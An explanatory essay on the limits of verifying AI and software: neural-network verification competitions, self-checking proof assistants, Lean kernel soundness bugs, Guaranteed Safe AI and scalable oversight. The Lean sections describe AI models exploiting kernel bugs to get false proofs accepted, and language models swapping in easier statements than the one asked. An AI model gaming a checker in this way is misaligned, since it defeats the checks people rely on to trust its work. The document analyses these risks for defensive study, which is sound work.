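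Ladner and colleagues describe a set of test problems that uses such an encoding. Each variable of the formula becomes an input between 0 and 1. One way to build the rest is as follows:

- For a clause such as "x or not y or z", add the neuron ReLU(1 − x − (1 − y) − z). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the neuron outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Let the first output of the network be 1 minus the sum of these neurons. It equals 1 exactly when every clause is true.
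- For each variable x, add the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 1). Their difference is 0 if x is 0 or 1, and positive in between. Let the second output be the sum of these differences.

The formula can be made true exactly when some input gives a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve SAT quickly, which would imply that P equals NP.

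Deciding whether a network is safe, meaning that no violating input exists, is *coNP-complete*, so deciding whether a violating input does exist is NP-complete. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that verifying the safety of AI policies is also coNP-complete and warns that a check could take longer than the age of the universe. This hardness concerns the worst case. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, despite the 2^300 possible patterns.

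### When a transformer is Turing-complete

A *transformer*, the kind of network behind large language models, reads a sequence of words or word fragments, called tokens, and produces the next token. It can then read its own output and continue, so the growing text serves as memory. A system is *Turing-complete* if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Agarwal cites several proofs that transformers are Turing-complete under certain conditions. The conditions must include some form of unlimited memory, such as a text that can grow forever or numbers with unlimited precision. Rice's theorem applies to transformers that meet these conditions.

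Agarwal concedes that deployed language models with a fixed context window and finite precision are not Turing-complete in this sense. A window of 1,000 tokens, each drawn from 100,000 possible tokens, can hold about 10^5000 different texts. If the model always chooses the most likely next token, it must eventually return to an earlier text and repeat itself. Verifying such a model is therefore decidable in principle, but nobody can search 10^5000 texts. If the model can also write and run programs, a verifier of everything it might do has to judge those programs as well.

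### How the tools work and how much they solve

Practical tools avoid checking most on-off patterns by computing bounds. In the simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, a verifier starts with the range of each input and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. If the final range lies inside Y, the claim holds. If a neuron's range never crosses zero, the neuron is either on or off throughout X, so the verifier does not have to consider both cases.

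The ranges can be too wide. Suppose two neurons both output x, where x lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. If the verifier splits the inputs into two halves, each half gives a range from −0.5 to 0.5. The strongest tools use tighter bounds and keep splitting the inputs or the on-off cases until they prove the claim, find a violation or run out of time.

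Two networks that behave identically can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that its behaviour stays the same but more neurons are on for some inputs in X and off for others. The competition used the rewritten networks to test the tools.

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026. Its main track had 3,373 problems about 467 networks, which had between about a hundred and 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, or 94%. It proved 1,982 claims and found violations of another 1,182. A deliberately simple baseline tool settled 46%. The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problem sets.

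| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs | Problems | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| CORA, small images | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 84% |
| CIFAR-100, small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

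Difficulty depends on more than network size. The image generators are much larger than the CORA networks, but they have only five inputs, and the tools had an average of about 17 minutes per problem, compared with 30 seconds for the CORA networks. The shares also depend on how the problems were selected. The CIFAR-100 set leaves out images that a basic method can verify. Another set deliberately included problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and α,β-CROWN settled 63% of that set in the competition.

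Training a network to be easy to verify lowers its accuracy. One image classifier in the competition labels 57% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35% that no change of up to 8/255 in each pixel would make the label wrong. Most of the networks are also far smaller than large language models, which have billions of parameters. The two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 each.

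Tools can verify some claims about language, but only for part of a system. The competition's safeNLP problems include questions people ask to find out whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies the list. The tools verify that the small network correctly classifies every list within a given box, but not that the language model places every sentence with the same meaning inside that box.

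### Wrong verdicts

The organisers recorded wrong results, or reports of a violation without a valid counterexample, for eight of the thirteen tools. Agate had 955 of these, which its developer attributes mostly to a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and the winner had one. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and had none.

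These counts are more reliable for violations than for proofs. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems in advance, so the rules treat "the claim holds" as correct unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool that wrongly accepts a claim therefore scores full points if nobody finds the violation.

SobolBox is a tool that searches for violations by trying inputs. It reports that a claim holds if the outputs it has found stay within bounds, and its developer says these verdicts are unsound. SobolBox still received credit for nine proven claims on the image generators, while no other tool received credit for more than eight.

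Two problem sets address this directly. One applies the encoding to 50 logical formulas that can be made true and 50 that can't, so the right answers are known. The other hides violations where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. The organisers also hope eventually to require a proof with every report that a claim holds.

### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but deployed networks use *floating-point* numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit format can represent 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217. Suppose a network takes an input x between 0.5 and 1, adds 16,777,216, applies a ReLU and subtracts 16,777,216. With real numbers the output is x, so a verifier can correctly prove that it is at least 0.5. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum rounds to 16,777,216 and the output is 0. The 32-bit output would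 be x if the software combined the two constants before adding x, a change that makes no difference here with real numbers.

A property proved for the mathematical network can therefore fail for the deployed one. It can also hold on one computer and fail on another that adds the same numbers in a different order. PyRAT's developers say that their tool accounts for rounding on ordinary processors, though it also uses graphics processors for large networks.

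Rounding also makes it harder to judge a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs and outputs missed the specification by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the question, so one tool could prove a claim while another refuted it, and the organisers might have to count both as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to meet the specification exactly and ran the network with one fixed version of the software. If the output missed a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still received full points, but the organisers did not penalise tools that had proved the claim. They acknowledge that their reference software rounds too, so the verdict in borderline cases still depends on the implementation.

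### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal argues that no tractable (polynomial-time) verifier for AI alignment can be both sound and complete. One theorem, the *semantic barrier*, relies on the complexity results above. Another, the *statistical barrier*, is that a tractable verifier can run a system on only finitely many inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system might agree on all of them.

If P ≠ NP, the semantic barrier holds for ReLU networks and linear specifications, and this is enough to establish the trilemma for them. But Agarwal states the barrier for every non-trivial property of a network's behaviour, which is too broad. For example, "the network outputs 1 when the input is 0" is a non-trivial property, but running the network once is enough to check it.

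Agarwal illustrates the statistical barrier with a classifier that has one parameter θ. For an input x between 0 and 1, it outputs 1 if x > θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. Suppose a verifier tests a classifier on the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. An aligned classifier with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 both output 1 every time. A sound verifier that has only these outputs must reject both, so it is not complete.

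But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, including θ. The verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05. This check is sound, complete and fast. The proof counts only the inputs the verifier tries and leaves out what the verifier can learn from the parameters.

Even without access to θ, a verifier can almost decide the example with one input. If the classifier outputs 1 for x = 0.05, then θ is below 0.05 and the classifier is aligned. A verifier that accepts only in this case is sound, and the only aligned classifier it misses is the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal proves that any fixed set of n inputs can leave a range of aligned classifiers of width at least 1/(2(n + 1)) uncertified, which is 0.05 for nine inputs. But in the proof, Agarwal sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the verifier has chosen its inputs, whereas a tester would normally know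 the boundary before choosing the tests.

Agarwal also claims that the statistical barrier would remain even if P = NP. But if P = NP, a verifier that reads the parameters could correctly decide in polynomial time whether any given ReLU network meets a linear specification.

An experiment that Agarwal presents as confirmation has a different explanation. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square, then applied interval bounds to increasingly large parts of it. The method certified parts covering up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. Interval bounds do not depend on trying inputs, so a shortage of trials cannot explain the inconclusive results. The bounds may have been too wide, or the network may violate the claim somewhere, since its accuracy on a grid of test points was only 95%. A complete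 verifier could easily determine whether the network violates the claim, because 32 ReLUs divide the square into at most 529 pieces and the network is linear on each.

### What black-box tests can establish

The statistical barrier does apply to *black-box* testing, in which the tester can choose inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the system. The tester may then lack information that no amount of computation can supply.

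Luo and Xu give a small example in which someone has read the first three of a logical formula's four clauses. Those three, "x or y", "x or not y" and "not x or y", are all true only if x and y are both true. The whole formula can be made true if the fourth clause is "x or y", but not if it is "not x or not y". The reader therefore can't tell whether the formula can be made true by reasoning about the first three clauses alone, and has to read the fourth. Partial information is sometimes enough. If two of the clauses are "x" and "not x", the formula cannot be made true whatever the others are.

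The same applies to black-box tests. One bad output proves that a system violates a claim. The black-box tool SobolBox found 42 of the 47 violations that the best tools found in ACAS Xu. But good outputs prove a claim about all inputs only if the tester has tried every input or knows something else about the system.

Suppose a program reads a 64-bit number and deletes the protected file if the number equals a secret one. The program has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs. A billion different random tests have about a one in 18 billion chance of including the secret number. Even a tester who has tried every number but one cannot soundly approve the program.

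Random tests can still support an upper limit on how often a system fails. If it fails on at least 0.1% of the inputs it will meet, the chance that it passes 3,000 independent tests drawn from the same inputs is at most about 5%. Agarwal recommends stating such guarantees with their error rate and the range of inputs they cover, and places benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, in this category. The estimate does not apply to a user who searches for the secret number, or to kinds of input the tests left out.

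A verifier that can read the program will find the comparison with the secret number and the deletion command that follows it. But the program could instead scramble its input with a function that is hard to reverse and compare the result with a stored value. The verifier would then have all the relevant information and might still be unable to work out in a reasonable time whether any input triggers the deletion. If it couldn't, it would have to withhold approval to remain sound, even if no such input exists.

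## Sound verifiers in use, and checkers that check themselves

Most practical verifiers are total and sound but incomplete, so they reject some safe programs. Programmers then have to rewrite those programs or supply a proof. This works well if the verifier rejects few useful programs and has no errors itself.

### A static analyser rejects a harmless program

Consider this program:

```
x := 0
repeat forever:
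    x := x + 2
    if x = 7:
        delete the protected file
```

The program is safe because x is always even. A simple static analyser keeps a range for each variable, much as interval bound propagation does for neurons. The variable x starts at 0, lies between 0 and 2 after one pass through the loop, and lies between 0 and 4 after two. This range would grow forever, so the analyser tries the range of all numbers from 0 upwards and checks that another pass keeps x within it, which it does.

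This kind of guess, called *widening*, makes the analyser total. The analyser is also sound, because the range includes every value x can take. But the range includes 7 as well, so the analyser cannot rule out the deletion and does not accept the program.

A better analyser could also record whether each variable is odd or even, and it would accept this program. It would still reject a program that increases two counters together and deletes the file if they ever differ, because accepting that program requires a record of how the counters are related. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published a general theory of such approximations, *abstract interpretation*, in 1977. Any analyser improved in this way still fails to accept some safe programs, including its own diagonal program.

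A sound verifier may still raise no false alarms on the programs that matter. In 2003 the analyser Astrée checked 132,000 lines of Airbus A340 flight-control code for errors such as division by zero and, according to its developers, raised no false alarms. They had designed it for this family of programs, which do not use recursion or request memory while running.

### A language in which every program stops

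One can also restrict the programming language. Suppose its only loops have the form "repeat n times", with n fixed before the loop starts, and no function may call itself. Every program then stops. If programs take no input, a verifier can run each one to the end in a sealed copy of the computer and see whether it deletes the file. This verifier is total, sound and complete for the language, although it may take a very long time.

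Nobody can write that verifier in the language it judges, because its diagonal program would then belong to the language too. For a similar reason, the language cannot contain an ordinary interpreter for itself. Suppose it contained a program I(p, x) that returns the output of any program p on the number x. Since program texts can be coded as numbers, we could define

$$d(x) = I(x,x) + 1$$

Running d on its own code number would give d(d) = I(d, d) + 1 = d(d) + 1, which is impossible here because d(d) has to return a number. In an ordinary language there is no contradiction, because d(d) can run forever.

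Every program in the language F-omega stops, yet *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) presents an interpreter for F-omega written in F-omega itself. The interpreter reads a typed representation of a program rather than plain text or a code number, and the representation's type records the program's type, such as "function from numbers to numbers". Building d would require using x both as the representation of a function and as the number given to that function, which the type checker rejects.

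The impossibility proof still rules out an interpreter that reads every program as a number. So no F-omega program can translate the code numbers of all such functions into their typed representations, because this translation followed by the interpreter for typed representations would give us I, which the proof rules out.

Some safety claims about programs that always halt are still undecidable if the programs can read inputs of any length, as the earlier example of such a system showed.

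### Proofs that come with the program

A verifier can also leave the search for a proof to someone else. In *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the user's safety policy. The user's computer derives a logical statement that implies the program is safe, then checks that the proof establishes it. For the program with the even counter, the supplier could send the claim "x is even at the start of every pass". The checker then only has to confirm that 0 is even, that adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and that 7 is not even.

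The supplier may find the proof by any method, and the user does not have to trust the supplier. If someone alters the program in transit, the statement to be proved may change too. The checker then rejects the proof unless it still fits, in which case the altered program also obeys the policy. Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic inside an operating system. The check took a few milliseconds and had to run only once, before the program was installed.

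Such a checker is total, and it is sound if its logic is sound. It is complete for the claim "this text is a proof of that statement", but not for safety, because some safe programs cannot be proved safe in its logic. The trusted base consists of the checker, the procedure that works out the statement to be proved, the safety policy and the hardware. The checker can be far smaller than a program that searches for proofs, but an error in it could let an unsafe program through.

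### Who checks the checker

Mathematicians use similar checkers. A *proof assistant* is a program that helps people write formal proofs. It passes every proof to a smaller component, the *kernel*, for checking. If we verify the kernel with another checker, we then have to verify that checker too. Yampolskiy describes this regress and notes that a verifier that checks itself does not avoid it, because a faulty verifier could wrongly certify itself as correct.

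*Test "nat-rec-rules"*, a test for kernels of the proof assistant Lean, illustrates the danger. When a file defines a data type, a kernel should work out the rules for that type and compare them with the rules supplied in the file. A faulty kernel might compare the supplied rules with themselves, and they would always match. The test supplies a wrong rule for the natural numbers, and such a kernel accepts both the rule and a proof of a contradiction.

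A kernel can fail because its logic is inconsistent or because its code implements the logic incorrectly. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent logic cannot prove its own consistency, but it may still be able to prove that the code follows its rules.

John Harrison examined both sources of failure in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006). HOL Light is a proof assistant with a kernel of about 400 lines. To prove the kernel's logic sound, Harrison needed a collection of sets large enough to interpret everything in the logic, and the logic cannot prove that such a collection exists. He got around this in two ways:

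- He weakened the target by removing the axiom that an infinite set exists. HOL Light can prove the remaining logic sound.
- He kept the whole logic as the target and gave HOL Light an extra axiom, which states that a sufficiently large collection of sets exists.

He verified a detailed model of the kernel, not the code that runs, and the model omitted the mechanism for introducing definitions. HOL Light itself also checks both proofs, so an error in the kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. But an accidental error is unlikely to affect exactly these proofs, and writing them requires examining every rule.

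Jared Davis built a prover called Milawa, which he described in his 2009 dissertation *A self-verifying theorem prover*. Milawa starts with a simple checker and can replace it with a more powerful one. It first has to prove that whenever the new checker accepts a sentence φ, the old checker's logic also has a proof of φ:

$$\text{new checker accepts } \varphi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$$

Löb's theorem does not prevent Milawa from proving this, because the statement is not the reflection principle □φ → φ. The new checker can take in one large step what the old one would need many smaller steps to prove, but it proves no new theorems. Milawa therefore shows that a system can approve its own successors without having to prove its logic sound.

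Magnus Myreen and Davis later used HOL4 to show that what Milawa proves is true. HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's and can define what it means for a Milawa formula to be true. Their theorem covers Milawa and the software that runs it, down to the machine code.

Candle (2022) is a version of HOL Light that Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues verified in HOL4, also down to machine code. They proved that every fact Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic. HOL4 has essentially the same logic as Candle, so Gödel's theorem applies here too. The team can prove in HOL4 that Candle follows the rules of its logic, but to prove those rules sound they must assume that a large enough collection of sets exists.

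In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues verified a checker for most of the logic of Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, in Coq itself. They assumed *normalisation*, which means that every well-formed expression finishes evaluating. In Coq, a proof is a kind of program, and normalisation implies that the logic is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem Coq cannot prove normalisation. They describe the result as a move from trusting code to trusting a theory. Carneiro writes in *Lean4Lean* (2024) that they also assumed the correctness of the component that checks whether recursive definitions terminate, which had caused soundness bugs.

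### Lean4Lean

Carneiro's paper describes a checker for Lean, written in Lean, that can check Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics. In his tests this took 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the original C++ kernel.

The proof that the checker is correct cannot rely on normalisation, because some expressions in Lean can be evaluated forever. Carneiro adds that even if evaluation always finished, Gödel's theorem would make a proof of this in Lean unlikely. He therefore makes the checker stop with an error after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions. This limit makes the checker total but less complete, since a valid proof might exceed it, although nothing in Mathlib does.

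As of the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Carneiro has verified that the main functions for checking individual expressions accept only those that obey Lean's typing rules. The proof relies on some unproved conjectures about those rules. He has not yet verified the treatment of *inductive types*, which are data types built up step by step, like the natural numbers. He also has not verified the function that any usable kernel needs to add a new definition or theorem to those already accepted.

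The consistency of the rules is a separate claim. Carneiro had earlier proved it for an older version of Lean, assuming standard set theory and, for every n, the existence of n inaccessible cardinals, a kind of very large set. Lean 4 has new features that the earlier proof does not directly cover. As of January 2026, nobody had yet formalized the proof of soundness, according to the abstract of the POPL talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*.

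The unfinished verification has already exposed a soundness bug in the original kernel. To save time, the kernel stores some facts about each expression, including whether it contains variables, in a field of limited size. When an expression was nested deeply enough to overflow the field, the kernel printed an error message but continued with the value 0, which means "no variables". Carneiro found the bug when he could not prove a theorem about this code. He worked backwards to an expression nested 2^24 levels deep that could be used to derive a contradiction.

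### Where verified software fails

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, most of them in the widely used compilers GCC and LLVM.

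They also found bugs in CompCert, but none in its middle part, where every other compiler they tested had some. Some of the CompCert bugs were in a part that nobody had verified. Others came from CompCert's model of a PowerPC processor, which did not state that a certain number had to fit into 16 bits. After these bugs were fixed, testing that used six years of processor time found no further cases in which CompCert produced wrong code.

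In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| code that connects the verified part to the operating system and network | 11 |
| specification | 3 |
| verification tools | 2 |

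None of the bugs was an error in the protocols that the developers had verified, but some crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs violated assumptions of the proofs, mostly where verified and unverified code meet. Fonseca's team built a testing tool for these boundaries that could find 13 of the 16 bugs.

Developers can also disagree about what counts as verified. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) says the company reported five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries in February 2026. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the code it had verified. Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute, but a library can contain both verified code and bugs, so a user needs to know which parts the proof covers.

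### Bugs in Lean's kernel

For most of its history, Lean had to withstand honest mistakes. In July and August 2026, its developers fixed several bugs that someone could deliberately exploit to prove a false statement. AI models had helped find some of them.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language.

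According to the developers' postmortem, which skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel did not check one part of certain inductive types. Nanoda did check that part, but a different bug led it to accept the faulty expression placed there. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so the current version would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

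Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied the kernel's code for inductive types. That code was one of the parts of Lean4Lean he had not yet verified.

The next table lists this bug and others from the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), Lean 4.32.2 (2026) and Lean 4.33.1 (2026). Comparator is the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people or programs that may be dishonest.

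| Release date | What went wrong | Could another check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | a program running alongside the kernel could trick it into accepting a false proof | yes, comparator |
| 28 July | the kernel did not check part of some inductive types | not comparator alone; yes, an up-to-date nanoda |
| 21 August | the kernel took some expressions that it could not classify for non-propositions | not nanoda, which accepted the false proof |
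| 21 August | the kernel combined the results of separate equality tests | yes, nanoda |
| 21 August | a counter overflowed and corrupted the computer's memory | yes, nanoda |

Two of the bugs arose because one part of the kernel treated an inconclusive result from an incomplete test as a definite answer. One test checked whether an expression was a proposition. When it could not determine this, it returned "no" instead of reporting an error, so the kernel skipped a safety check that applies to propositions.

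The other concerned a test for whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test was sound but incomplete, so it could confirm that a equals b and b equals c but not that a equals c. To save time, the kernel combined earlier results, which led it to return "yes" for a and c too. That result was true, but the kernel's result for the same pair now depended on what it had tested before. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the problem using the company's internal models and reported it. An OpenAI agent then used it to build a data type with incompatible rules and derived a contradiction. A sound component can therefore make the whole system unsound if other parts rely on it to miss the same cases every time.

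Checking a proof with two kernels reduces the risk, but less so if the kernels share errors. One bug in the table affected both Lean and nanoda, although different people wrote them in different languages. People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out in discussing the Collatz case.

Other errors lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short bogus proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploits a bug in a function that extracts part of a string. Lean's users can choose to compile and run a calculation and accept its result as part of a proof. The trusted base then includes the compiler and everything it relies on. Carneiro calls this feature "unsound by design" and notes that Mathlib avoids it.

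### AI-written proofs

An AI model that writes Lean proofs has the same role as the supplier in proof-carrying code. Nobody has to trust the model or understand how it found the proof, as long as the kernel and the formal statement are right.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that its model had also written a Lean proof of each result.

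A much larger release followed in October. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, it contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, and the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Few mathematicians could referee that many papers, so automatic checking matters. But Free Press Journal reports in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* that only some of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI said the others might contain errors. The manuscripts came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, so we can infer little from them about how often the model fails.

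A Lean proof does not show how it was found. OpenAI said that a single AI agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that such claims should be treated as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. His doubt about how the papers were produced can be justified even if every theorem is correct.

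The formal statement may also differ from what people take it to mean. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines the plus sign for natural numbers as multiplication, and the second proves "1 + 0 = 0". The proof is valid, because 1 × 0 is 0. Lean's usual tools accept it and display the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0", without showing that the plus sign has been redefined.

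In a long proof, a change like this may be harder to notice. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) warns that language models sometimes replace a problem with one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. Someone therefore has to check the formal statement and every definition it depends on against the intended meaning. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but no kernel can do it, because the intended meaning is not part of its input.

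AI-written proofs also weaken an argument for trusting a kernel. A human author's accidental mistake would get through only if it happened to trigger a rare kernel bug. A model trained or instructed to produce whatever the kernel accepts might find such a bug and exploit it, since a false proof that passes counts as a success. Lean's developers now recommend extra checks for proofs that may be malicious, and anyone who rewards an AI system for accepted proofs has reason to use those checks too.

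### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed to extend this approach to what AI systems do in the world. Their framework has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that anyone can check that the system meets the specification in the world model.

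For the protected file, the world model would describe the computer, its operating system and its disk. The specification would require that the file survive, and the system would perform only actions that come with a proof of safety. The diagonal argument does not rule this out, because the verifier can reject actions it cannot prove safe.

However, the guarantee depends on the world model being accurate. Suppose that in the model, reading one part of the computer's memory never changes another. On some memory chips this is false, because reading the same cells many thousands of times can change the contents of neighbouring cells. A program could then damage the file without writing to it, even though the proof is valid within the model.

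Andrew Dickson makes this kind of objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is about symbols, and gives strong guarantees about the physical world only if the symbols describe that world accurately. For many of the most serious risks from AI, no such description is foreseeable. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require a detailed model of how it affects living cells and human bodies, as well as precise data about the starting conditions, which are often impossible to measure.

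Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on the model, but they do not ask for a complete model of the world, only as much detail as the task needs. For an AI system that controls a power grid or a chemical plant, the model could cover only that setting, with safety limits that engineers already know how to state. A model can also include uncertainty, which lets the verifier prove an upper limit on the probability of harm.

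Another reply is that a world model can allow for a wider range of outcomes than will ever occur, instead of predicting exactly what will happen. The static analyser did this with the values of x. If the real outcome always lies within that range, every approval is correct, but the verifier also rejects some safe actions.

This reply works best where people have built the surroundings, as with software and much industrial equipment. For biology or human behaviour, a range wide enough to be safe may include a disaster after almost any action, so the verifier would approve almost nothing. Showing that the range is wide enough takes measurements and experience, not proof, and these are the kinds of evidence that formal guarantees were meant to improve on. The framework still has an advantage over testing alone, because it requires developers to write down their assumptions about the world so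 that others can examine and test them.

In 2024 the British research agency ARIA started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. The advances of 2026 help mainly with the verifier. AI models can now write proofs that few people could have written, and Lean's developers have strengthened its kernel in response to the attacks on it. But a theorem about numbers does not need a world model, so OpenAI's manuscripts are little evidence that anyone can write an adequate world model for a laboratory or a city.

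## Oversight of a stronger system by a weaker verifier

Lean's kernel can check proofs written by AI models far more capable than it is. But most of what an AI system produces comes without a formal proof, so a person or a weaker model has to judge it. AI researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. Some critics think this problem leads to a regress that no theory of verification can stop.

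### The regress of verifiers

As with proof assistants, every checker seems to need a checker of its own. Yampolskiy adds that the chain usually ends with a single human, whose brain nobody knows how to verify. He concludes that AI cannot be verified, since an AI system can itself serve as a verifier. He means that certainty is impossible, because he also grants that probabilistic checks could give us as much assurance as we are willing to commit resources to. If six checkers each miss an error one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all six miss the same error one time in a million. But the bug that Lean shared with nanoda shows that it is hard to make checkers' mistakes independent.

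Gumbau Mezquita turns the regress into a theorem about a *supervisory tower*, in which a system M₁ supervises M₀, M₂ supervises M₁, and so on. According to the theorem, no finite tower can guarantee that M₀ stays safe, because nobody has certified the supervisor at the top. The proof assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself in ways that can make a safe version unsafe. It then applies the earlier theorem about self-modification to each supervisor. But the earlier theorem only rules out a procedure that works for all programs, so someone might still prove one particular supervisor reliable. The proof's assumption can also fail, because developers can stop a supervisor from rewriting itself.

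The argument depends on the premise that an adequate supervisor of a general AI system must itself be a general AI system. Gumbau Mezquita argues for this premise in a remark but does not prove it. The reasoning is that a weaker supervisor can observe only a finite part of the system's behaviour, so it could miss misbehaviour elsewhere. To cover all of the behaviour, the supervisor must be able to represent it, which supposedly makes the supervisor Turing-complete too.

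This is a fair description of black-box testing, but a supervisor can also read code and proofs. A proof checker for Peano arithmetic handles statements about every program, including programs that run forever, and still finishes on every proof. The checker doesn't have to be powerful, even though the proofs need an expressive language. Gumbau Mezquita grants elsewhere that a verifier stays fast if the AI system must supply a proof, as in proof-carrying code. So checking can take much less power than acting when a short proof exists. Interactive proofs extend this to many claims with no known short proof.

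### Questioning a stronger prover

In an interactive proof, a verifier V with limited time makes random choices and exchanges messages with a prover P of unlimited power. For a claim x and two fixed numbers c and s, with c greater than s:

- *Completeness:* if x is true, an honest prover P makes V accept with probability at least c.
- *Soundness:* if x is false, every prover P* makes V accept with probability at most s.

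Common values are c = 2/3 and s = 1/3. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) uses a stricter definition in which both error probabilities are negligible for long claims. Repetition reduces the errors. If V always accepts true claims and accepts a false one with probability at most 1/3, the chance that it accepts a false claim in all 20 of 20 independent rounds is at most about one in 3.5 billion.

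The *sum-check protocol* shows how this works. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) treats it in the proof assistant Isabelle. Suppose a program reads three bits x, y and z, and deletes the protected file when x is 1, unless y and z are both 1. Let

$$g(x,y,z) = x(1 - yz)$$

which is 1 for harmful inputs and 0 for the others. The prover claims that g adds up to 3 over the eight possible inputs. V could easily add up eight values, but the protocol works in the same way for 300 bits.

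All calculations are modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts. In each round, the prover sends a formula with one variable left open and the later variables summed over 0 and 1. V checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the right total, then picks a random number from 0 to 100 for that variable.

| Round | Formula from the prover | Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | V's random choice | Sum required next |
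|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3X | 0 + 3 = 3 | x = 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 − 10Y | 20 + 10 = 30 | y = 7 | −50, or 51 |
| 3 | 10 − 70Z | 10 − 60 = −50, or 51 | z = 4 | none |

At z = 4 the last formula gives −270, which is 33 modulo 101. V computes g(10, 7, 4) = 10 × (1 − 28) = −270 from the program. The results agree, so V accepts.

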